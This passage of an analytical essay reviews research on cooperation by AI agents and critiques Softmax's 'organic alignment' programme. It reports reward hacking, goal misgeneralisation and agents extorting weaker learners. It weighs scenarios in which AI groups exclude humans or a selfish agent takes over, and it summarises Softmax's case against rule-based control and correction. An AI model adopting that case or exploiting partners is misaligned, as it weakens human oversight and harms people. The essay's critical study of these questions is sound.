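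The punishment a model received in one round also had almost no correlation with the punishment it dealt in the next (between −0.13 and +0.12). Some models punished the most conspicuous contributor at the start, before there was any history to respond to. This looks more like a habit than a strategy. The fall in contributions is harder to interpret, because contributing less is sensible if generous players are punished.

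Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. These results are consistent with GPT-4o cooperating out of habit and o3-mini calculating its payoff, but both are old models.

A habit of cooperating may depend on how a game is worded. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes that evaluators vary an AI system's options, roles, beliefs and payoffs before deployment, and check that its choices stay the same when only the description changes. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) contains two prompts suited to this check. Both describe ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but one names the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other asks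 the model to choose between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. An agent that cares only about payoffs, whether its own or its partner's, should play both versions the same way.

*Social Catalysts* (2026) combines two other tests. Ten language models play a public goods game in which each token contributed returns 0.3 to every player. The models either know when the game ends or do not, and contribute either publicly or anonymously. A calculating agent should contribute most when the end is unknown and its contributions are public, while a caring agent should respond less to either condition. People show mixed motives in such tests. In a laboratory helping game where only half of the participants could build a reputation at any one time, participants helped more when their reputation was at stake, but some also helped when it was not.

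### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent may learn an aim that matches its reward during training but departs from it afterwards. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) defines it as an agent keeping its capabilities in unfamiliar conditions but pursuing the wrong objective. An agent that simply becomes confused does not fit this definition.

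In the best-known demonstration, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the coin was placed at random instead, the agent still ran skilfully to the end. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues published the same year, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained beside an expert that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the expert was replaced by a companion that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though this lowered its reward.

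Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Although every label was right, the model learned to pick option A rather than the correct answer.

Whether an agent has misgeneralised depends on what its training rewarded. If each agent is rewarded only for its own score, an agent that reciprocates to raise that score has learned the rewarded aim, and one that cares about its partner has misgeneralised. The reverse is true if the reward includes the partner's welfare. Designers who reward agents only for their own scores but hope they will care about their partners are therefore hoping the agents will misgeneralise.

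*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recommends training in situations where the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behaviour. The method selects situations with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that always runs to the end of the level has no regret when the coin is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so training gives it more levels with the coin elsewhere.

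Adding training situations that distinguish concern for others from self-interested calculation helps produce a cooperative aim only if the reward in those situations favours cooperation. Last rounds and partners who cannot retaliate are two such situations. But if the game still rewards each agent for its own score, training in these situations teaches the agent to exploit them.

### Moral rewards and conduct outside the game

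Designers can instead reward moral conduct directly. In 2024, Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned a language model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two schools of ethics. The utilitarian reward is the two players' total payoff, which removes the dilemma because cooperating raises the total even against a permanent defector. The deontological reward penalizes the agent for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both avoid this penalty, so even an explicit moral reward can leave open which strategy the model learns.

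A model that had learned to play selfishly gave up that strategy after further training with a moral reward. Later training on selfish rewards might also remove a moral strategy. Some of the strategies carried over to other games with two players and two actions, but *MoralReason* (2025) argues that these games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had generalised a moral framework. In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant and colleagues also criticise hand-written moral rewards as simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to different users, and suggest combining them with reward models learned from people's preferences.

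A harder test is whether training on games changes behaviour outside them. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained three models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner. One version of each model learned from its own payoff alone. A second also received a moral reward for its actions, as in Tennant's work, and a third received one for its reasoning, which a separate language model graded. Singh then gave the models 30 short stories on topics such as corruption, loyalty and the allocation of scarce resources, each with four possible actions. The table shows how unethical their choices were on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

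| Model | No game training | Own payoff only | Moral reward for actions | Moral reward for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.065 | 0.072 |

Moral training improved the largest model's choices, but the smaller Gemma model chose worse after every kind of game training. These results are weak evidence of transfer because there were only 30 stories and the differences were a few hundredths. Training on the model's own payoff also had no consistent effect. This training may not have taught exploitation, because a patient selfish agent does best by cooperating with tit-for-tat.

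The moral rewards also had an unintended effect on the largest model. Its accuracy on 200 yes-or-no questions about right and wrong fell from 78% to 66.5% with either moral reward, but only to 77.5% when it was trained on its own payoff. Singh checked that malformed answers did not cause the drop. The model had changed its judgements, so it answered direct moral questions less accurately even though its choices in the stories had improved.

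*Pedagogical Games*, the 2026 follow-up to Tennant's experiments, offers stronger evidence of transfer. Models trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when they had trained on repeated public goods games, not pairwise reciprocity games, and when the game's complexity suited the model's ability. This may be because an agent can solve a pairwise game by reacting to its partner's last move, whereas a contribution to a public good helps several players at once and gives the agent no single partner to react to. If so, pairwise games, which researchers have studied most, may be the least suitable for teaching an aim that extends beyond the training games.

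Fine-tuning a language model on narrow examples, such as harmful advice or ways of cheating a reward, can make it misbehave broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions* presents this as a recent form of unintended generalisation. Training on social games may also teach skills that serve any aim. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that models trained on games with hidden roles became better at inferring those roles and predicting other players' decisions, while the change in their social behaviour depended on the reward.

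### Which preferences selection favours

Economists have studied a version of the same problem in evolution, which selects for success regardless of motive. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari helped found in 1992, individuals inherit preferences instead of strategies. They act on these preferences, and the material payoffs determine which preferences spread. A preference for something other than one's own payoff can survive if it ends up producing a higher material payoff.

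In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) showed that individuals who want to answer harm with harm can be more successful if others can see that preference, even though retaliation comes too late to prevent the damage. A selfish victim would not retaliate, because retaliating would only add to the loss, and a potential attacker knows this. Someone who visibly wants revenge is therefore less likely to be attacked.

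Visible preferences need not be kind, as an example in Alger (2023), *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, shows. Two people fish in the same lake with efforts x and y, and the first earns

(10 − y/2)x − x².

If both maximise their own payoffs, each chooses an effort of 4 and earns 16. A spiteful newcomer wants a high payoff for itself and a low one for the other, with half as much weight on the second. It fishes harder, with an effort of 4.52, and the other anticipates this and cuts back to 3.87. The newcomer then earns 16.02 and the other 14.98, so spite can invade a population of payoff-maximisers.

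Alger gives the general result for preferences of the form "own payoff plus α times the other's", where each pair has a single equilibrium and each player's effort affects the other's payoff. If more effort by one player makes effort less worthwhile for the other, as on the lake, a stable α must be negative. If it makes effort more worthwhile, as in teamwork, α must be positive, and if it makes no difference, α must be zero. With the fishing formula written as (m + ky)x − x², the stable α is k/(2 − k), which is −1/5 on the lake, where k = −1/2, and +1/3 in a team where k = +1/2. Akçay and colleagues have a biological model in which partners keep adjusting to each other until they reach an agreement. The model also predicts more effort than selfish players would make when efforts reinforce each other.

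This advantage disappears if preferences are hidden and partners meet at random, because nobody can respond to another's preference. In a very large population with continuous payoffs and preferences, and a continuous range of strategies, the selfish preference is then stable against every preference that would lead to different behaviour.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that hidden preferences can still be partly moral if like tends to meet like. Let w(x, y) be the payoff from playing x against y. A player they call Homo moralis maximises

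(1 − κ) × w(x, y) + κ × w(x, x).

The first part is the player's actual payoff. The second is what the player would earn if its partner made the same choice. The player's degree of morality, κ, lies between 0 and 1. Selection favours κ = r, where r is the probability that a newcomer with a rare preference meets another newcomer of the same kind.

The reason is that a rare newcomer who plays z among residents who play x earns (1 − r) × w(z, x) + r × w(z, z) on average. A Homo moralis with κ = r maximises this amount, so the residents already play the strategy that would be best for a newcomer. The result assumes a very large population in which paired individuals choose from the same options and know how common each preference is, but not which one their partner has. Alger and Weibull's 2012 working paper adds that, if all kinds of newcomers can arise, a preference that leads to a single strategy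 is unstable when a Homo moralis with κ = r would not play that strategy.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma at the usual payoffs, a Homo moralis player always defects when κ is below 1/4 and always cooperates when it is above 2/3. Between those values, two such players cooperate with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is 2/3 when κ is 1/2. The earlier scheme that added half the co-player's payoff to an agent's reward also had an equilibrium at 2/3, but it was unstable, and one learner ended up exploiting the other. Two learners that maximise the Homo moralis formula in small steps return to the equilibrium, because each scores lower when it moves far from a choice that would work well if both made it.

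Homo moralis cooperates in a last round without valuing the partner's payoff. In a Stag Hunt where players get 2 each for hunting stag together and 1 for hunting hare, players with κ above 1/2 always choose the stag, whereas altruists can remain stuck hunting hare. The theory applies to a powerless partner only if each player could have been in either position.

Training against copies resembles a high r, and training against unrelated partners resembles a low r. By analogy, self-play might favour agents that choose as if their partners will make the same choice. The analogy is loose, because gradient training changes one agent's policy step by step and may not reach the equilibria that the theory assumes.

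In the 2025 version of their paper, Lu and colleagues used the theory to calculate the best moves of a selfish player and of a Homo moralis in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves after the other. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those moves. A model trained this way may learn the moral preference or only the moves that preference implies, so the original problem remains.

### Evolved rewards in learning agents

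*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combined learning with the evolution of preferences. Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played Cleanup or Harvest. Each agent learned from the game's reward plus an intrinsic reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from the players' recent rewards. Reinforcement learning changed the agents' policies quickly, and evolution changed the reward networks slowly by copying and mutating successful ones.

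| Partners | Reward network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | A group total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent, selected on that agent's score | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| Grouped by recent cooperation | None | No better |
| Grouped by recent cooperation | One per agent, selected on that agent's score | High in both games |
| Random | One for all five players, selected on their total score | About as high |

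The results with a separate network for each agent match the theory. Selection made the reward networks selfish when partners were random, but favoured networks that supported cooperation when cooperators met cooperators. Grouping alone did not help, so the evolved rewards were necessary. The shared network worked with random partners because Wang and colleagues selected it for the group's total score, so this result is not evidence that selection for individual success produces concern for others.

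Wang and colleagues could also look inside the evolved networks. In Cleanup, a simple network that rewarded an agent when other agents received rewards was enough. Harvest seemed to need two opposing terms, perhaps to keep others from taking too many apples. Reading a reward function is useful, but it shows only what training encourages, and the policy trained on it could still misgeneralise. The agents also knew each other's rewards perfectly, which agents outside a simulation rarely do.

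### Whether cooperation outlasts the need for partners

Training could plausibly produce real concern for others. A calculating agent has to estimate how long a relationship will last, whether its partner can retaliate and who else will hear about a defection. An agent that values its partner's welfare can skip these estimates and follow one rule in many games. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about people who care for each other, so training for cooperation may only need to strengthen something it has already learned. Concern may also help an agent learn, since Wang and colleagues suggest that an evolved social reward, like the inequality penalties described earlier, gives an agent an early signal of a distant loss to the group.

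However, simplicity does not clearly favour concern. The shortcut "choose option A" was simpler than answering the question, and "follow your companion" was simpler than learning the order of the spheres. Concern for a partner is simple to describe, but the agent must still work out what the partner wants. A capable agent can also learn when defection is safe, and if training rewards it for its own score, defecting in those cases raises its reward.

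Power determines how many exceptions there are. Take a grim-trigger partner, whose cooperation ends after one defection, and an agent that can leave and earn v a round without it. Exploiting the partner once and then leaving is worth 5 + dv/(1 − d), while staying and cooperating is worth 3/(1 − d). Staying is better only if

v ≤ 5 − 2/d.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 2.78. If the agent can earn only 1 a round elsewhere, it does best to cooperate. Once it has learned to do most of the partner's work itself and can earn 2.9 a round elsewhere, it does best to defect and leave, although neither its aim nor its partner has changed. Tests run while the agent still depended on its partner would not have revealed this. An agent that valued the partner's payoff as much as its own might also leave, but it would cooperate until it left, because cooperating in the last round gives the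 pair 6 and defecting gives them 5.

Few agents can be sure they will never need anyone again. Other agents may refuse to deal with a known defector, and the victim may have allies. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), from the Centre for Human Progress, draws a similar lesson from research on people, who sustain cooperation more easily when defections are seen by others and have consequences. But these safeguards work on a calculating agent only because it fears or needs agents other than its partner. They do not make it care about its partner, and they weaken as it depends less on others.

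Even an agent that really cares about its partners may not care about anyone else, just as the shared reward network evolved to raise the total for five players and nobody else. The Centre warns that agents able to bargain with one another could make deals that serve the people they represent at everyone else's expense, as the sellers in a price cartel do. It also points out that the sanctions that sustain cooperation can enforce harmful norms. None of the three aims rules out either problem.

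A test for a broader aim would therefore need a third party. Mutual cooperation gives the pair 4 points more per round than mutual defection, so if it also took 5 points from an outsider, the three together would be 1 point worse off. Agents that valued only each other would still cooperate, while agents that gave the outsider equal weight would stop.

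## The proposal to align AI by social learning

Softmax, a research lab founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, wants to extend an agent's concern step by step, from a few partners to a society that includes people. (Shear co-founded the streaming service Twitch and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023.) The lab puts agents into many-player games, where they are meant to learn when to share goals. It calls the intended result organic alignment.

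Alignment usually means that an AI system does what its developer or user intends. Softmax's mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines it as sharing fundamental goals. Organic alignment occurs when individuals who depend on one another also adopt their group's flourishing as a goal.

### The argument from cells

Softmax takes the body as its model of alignment. A liver cell and a muscle cell do different work, but both serve the organism, which has its own goals that are not simply the sum of theirs. Softmax sees the same process in animal packs, families and nations. People manage this process by intuition, using flags, rituals and stories, much as builders can put up a house without knowing structural physics. Softmax wants a mathematical theory before it works at scale, just as builders need calculations for a skyscraper.

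Softmax models its training plan on the way cells build bodies. Small groups of agents first learn to align with one another. Each successful group then acts as one larger agent, and these larger agents learn to align with one another. Softmax intends to repeat the cycle until the agents can align with humans.

Most AI companies try to control their systems through rules or obedience to a person. Softmax argues that control works until the rules or the person in charge are wrong, which becomes more likely as the system grows smarter. On this view, control is most reliable for weak systems, where it matters least, while an organically aligned agent should get better at aligning itself as it grows smarter.

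Critics of the programme want an AI that follows a specification precisely and accepts correction. Softmax grants that its method cannot produce an AI that matches a fixed specification. It replies that every specification simplifies what is good and will fail in situations its writers did not imagine, and that a perfectly obedient AI would also carry out its owner's mistakes.

By October 2026, Softmax was presenting the disagreement as one about trust. Its *Essays and research* lists two essays by Bloomin and Shear from that month. *Origins of Trust* assumes that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and contrasts two theories of where that trust comes from. *The Field of AI Alignment* compares the main approaches by their assumptions, funding and weakest points.

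The case against control is stronger than the case for social learning. Cells in a body carry nearly the same genes, and most can pass them on only if the whole body reproduces. In Alger and Weibull's theory, this corresponds to a value of r close to 1, where selection favours full morality. AI systems have no such tie to the people around them. Evolution also cannot design from the top down, so its reliance on cooperation among parts is little evidence of whether top-down design works.

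### What Softmax has built

The programme began with an idea inspired by the theory of kin selection. In the talk *metta learning love is all you need*, Bloomin proposed that agents share one another's rewards. Under kin selection, helping a relative at the helper's own expense can spread if the relative's gain, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss.

Metta AI, an open-source project, implemented this idea in a grid world. Agents harvest diamonds, convert them into energy, and spend the energy at an altar for reward. They can share energy or attack one another to steal resources. Kinship scores can vary from pair to pair or follow teams and clans. The designers expect agents to coordinate with close kin, negotiate with distant kin and compete with strangers.

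If a kinship score works like the weight w in the earlier section on rewards, even close kinship may not be enough to prevent exploitation. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, and at w = 1/2 one of two learners exploited the other.

Softmax's *the alignment league benchmark* describes a later test, which draws teams at random from a population of separate agents and measures which agents improve their teams' scores. If teams with a certain agent average 60 points and teams without it average 50, that agent counts as a good teammate, even if others scored the points. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents produce goods and fend off a rogue swarm, and can communicate only through movement and symbols such as a heart.

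Random teams are a sound choice, because private conventions help little with strangers. But all teammates receive the same score, so the game tests coordination and gives little evidence of whether an agent would exploit its partners if it could gain by doing so.

Softmax has since changed its tools. The package page for *cogames*, the software for playing and training in these games, now says only that a platform called Coworld has replaced it, without the training command. Softmax's *What is a Coworld?* describes a packaged game and a loop for working on it: run a match, read the logs, change the player or the game, and run it again. Softmax's home page, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, invites people and their coding agents to improve players for public leagues. Entrants can train a model, but they can also just rewrite a prompt or a program, so much of the learning may happen outside any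 model's weights.

Softmax's *Lobby* lists 44 games. One is a cooperative platform game in which players stand on each other to reach a flag, but many are contests, including a battle royale that ends with the members of the last team fighting each other. In Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, seven language models play the board game Diplomacy and negotiate in free text. Such games may teach an agent to understand others, but a league that rewards only winning also rewards deception that helps an agent win.

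Softmax's *Ledger* is the game closest to the experiments in earlier sections. It has eight seats, and each entrant supplies a prompt that tells the language model Claude how to play. Over 14 rounds, each player meets every other player twice. Half of the meetings are prisoner's dilemmas, 30% are trust games, and 20% are ultimatum games. Fair play earns a payoff of 6, exploiting a partner earns 10 to 12, and being exploited earns 0. All moves are public, and players can post reviews of their partners. A player's score is the median of its payoffs, so two colluding players can't raise each other's scores much in their two meetings.

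A good deal of exploitation can also leave the median unchanged. A player that exploits its partner in six meetings and plays fairly for 6 points in the other eight has a median of 6, the same as a player that is always fair. A player whose partners exploit it in six meetings can also have a median of 6.

Softmax has published very little measured evidence. Its research list consists of essays, and the Ledger page gives ratings but no cooperation rates. All seven entrants had the same rating and shared the win in round 359, apparently with a score of 6. This result is consistent with steady fair play, but also with several exploitative moves by each player. Since Claude plays for every entrant, the tie may reflect its existing behavior more than anything learned in the league.

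### The button poll

*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay Softmax published in April, discusses a poll that had spread on Twitter. In the poll's scenario, everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive.

People asked Claude, ChatGPT and Grok the question. According to Agarwal, models that answered quickly, or like a helpful assistant, often chose blue. Models that reasoned for longer, or had been trained heavily on formal problems, more often chose red. Agarwal attributes the quick answers to social habits that models absorb from human text and that training on human preferences reinforces. Training on mathematics and code teaches a model to ignore the story and look for the best action. Anyone who presses red survives whatever the others do, so red is never worse than blue for one's own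 survival.

Agarwal adds that this reasoning stays valid even for someone who values other lives above their own, apart from the small chance of a tie. That chance matters more than the essay allows. Take five people, and suppose that every number of blue votes among the other four is equally likely:

- With no or one other blue vote, pressing blue costs the fifth person's life and saves nobody.
- With two, it saves two lives.
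- With three or four, it changes nothing.

Pressing blue loses 2/5 of a life on average and saves 2 × 1/5 = 2/5, so someone who values all lives equally is indifferent. The same holds for any odd number of voters. If each of the other four tosses a coin instead, pressing blue saves 2 × 6/16 = 0.75 lives on average and loses 5/16 ≈ 0.31. Caring voters should press blue if they expect a close vote, and red if they are confident that blue will lose.

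Agarwal treats expectations about others as the main difficulty. People who want everyone to live should join the majority, and the worst outcome is a narrow defeat for blue, which kills nearly half of the voters. Everyone survives if just over half press blue, whereas red saves everyone only if all of them press it. Some people, such as small children, may press blue whatever the argument for red.

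The observation about reasoning is weak evidence. Agarwal warns that models can adopt different personas and that small changes in wording alter their answers. A quick answer also doesn't have to come from habit, since a language model can do some calculation without writing it out. Nobody dies if everyone presses red, so the poll is not a social dilemma and choosing red is not the same as defecting. The experiments on dilemmas described earlier are better evidence. Several found that models cooperated less when they reasoned longer, but reasoning favoured cooperation when models believed their co-player was similar to them.

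### Reinforcement learning from social evolution

As a remedy, Agarwal proposes a new kind of training, reinforcement learning from social evolution. Language models learned some programming by reading code, and improved greatly once developers trained them on tasks where a computer could check the result. They have also read a great deal about cooperation, so by analogy they now need practice in environments where bargaining, reputation, coalitions and broken trust have real consequences. This training should reward agents that reason well about other reasoners and maintain cooperation despite incentives to defect.

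The essay also lists what makes a cooperative norm useful. Other agents should be able to predict what its followers will do, weaker agents should be able to learn it, and small errors should not cause disaster. The norm should also be open to revision and should not require everyone to be exceptionally virtuous.

The analogy with programming is incomplete because a strategy's score depends on who else is playing, while a program's test results don't depend on what other programs do. Among agents that always defect, for example, defecting scores best. The proposal sets a goal for training but leaves out most of the method. The essay gives no formula for the reward, and the obvious candidates have known faults. Agents rewarded for their own scores usually learn to defect or to extort weaker learners, unless their partners and the rules keep them from gaining by it. In Melting Pot, agents rewarded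 for the group's total score were often easy for unfamiliar agents to exploit.

### Objections and replies

Softmax's *research that inspires us* describes cooperation through trade as "the seed of care" that can grow into full alignment. Critics doubt that such cooperation leads to care, since an agent may cooperate only because it benefits.

Shear replies that greater intelligence helps agents stay aligned if they are already close enough to a shared attractor, a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. But every agent has to keep realigning itself, and any step can go wrong. Shear compares failures of organic alignment to cancer and failures of control to coups.

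A small risk for each agent adds up quickly. If 1,000 agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong on any day, the chance that at least one goes wrong within a year is about 31%. Shear accepts that good intentions are not enough and adds that a body also needs an immune system. The critic answers that an immune system gives false security if attacking is much easier than defending.

The reply also assumes that greater intelligence does not move an agent away from the attractor. In the earlier grim-trigger example, an agent that learned to do its partner's work gained most by defecting and leaving. Intelligence helps an agent stay aligned if the agent already values the group, but whether it does is the point in dispute.

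A second objection is that AI systems might align with one another and come to see humans as outsiders or parasites. This worry is more serious because Softmax defines organic alignment as depending on mutual interdependence, and AI systems may come to need people less. The order of training adds to the risk, because agents that learn in groups of AI systems first meet humans as strangers, and Metta's agents are supposed to compete with strangers. In Baker's experiment, two agents allied and left a third to starve, which shows on a small scale that reciprocity can lead agents to exclude others. The benchmark's plans include human participants, and the newer leagues pair people with coding agents, but neither yet tests how a group of AI systems treats people who have little to offer it.

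Other critics expect a single maximising agent to beat a cooperative group. A more capable agent can steer events to gain still more influence, while agents that look after weaker ones have less to invest. If a selfish agent and a caring agent start with equal resources, and the selfish agent's grow by 10% a year and the caring agent's by 8%, the selfish agent will have 2.5 times as much after 50 years.

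Shear regards an agent that tries to take over everything as already cancerous, so the rest of the group should act against it. This can work if the others notice in time and together remain stronger than the agent. Some supporters of cooperative AI suggest that a larger agent could absorb smaller ones for mutual benefit, as early cells took in the bacteria that became mitochondria. That is little comfort to people, who might survive as parts of a larger system without any real say in it.

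Agarwal concedes that biological cooperation also has a bad record. Bodies develop cancers, and human societies have produced mass slavery, factory farming and the risk of nuclear war. Competing AI agents could become better at defecting and hiding their motives, and could settle into group behaviour that is hard to change. Agarwal answers that there may be many AI agents anyway, and that even a single powerful AI would have to deal with people, companies and governments. This is a good reason to study how agents cooperate, but it does not show that training them in groups makes them safer.

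### Results that would count for or against the programme

Softmax says on its home page that cooperation learned in its games carries over to the real world. A fair test would train some copies of one model in social games and others for equally long on single-player tasks, then have them all play unfamiliar dilemmas with unfamiliar partners, including people. The claim would gain support if the socially trained copies cooperated more, even where defection is safe, without becoming easier to exploit.

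The lab's claim that organic alignment grows stronger with intelligence needs to be tested at several levels of ability. Researchers could train small and large models in the same games and pair each with much weaker partners. If the claim is right, the larger models should treat those partners at least as well as the smaller models do. So far, the evidence from small agents points the other way. Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other but extorted simpler learners, though nobody had trained them for organic alignment.

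To test the worry about outsiders, researchers could let a group of AI systems learn to cooperate and then add a newcomer who depends on the group but contributes almost nothing. They could also add an agent trained only to accumulate resources, and vary how easily it can attack or conceal its plans. If the group abandoned the dependent newcomer, or if the resource-accumulating agent regularly took over, that would count heavily against the programme.

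Ledger could provide some evidence sooner. Softmax already records every move, so it could publish how often players cooperate and compare earlier rounds with round 14, after which no partner can retaliate. Running the same prompts on models from other developers would help separate the league's effect from Claude's existing tendencies.
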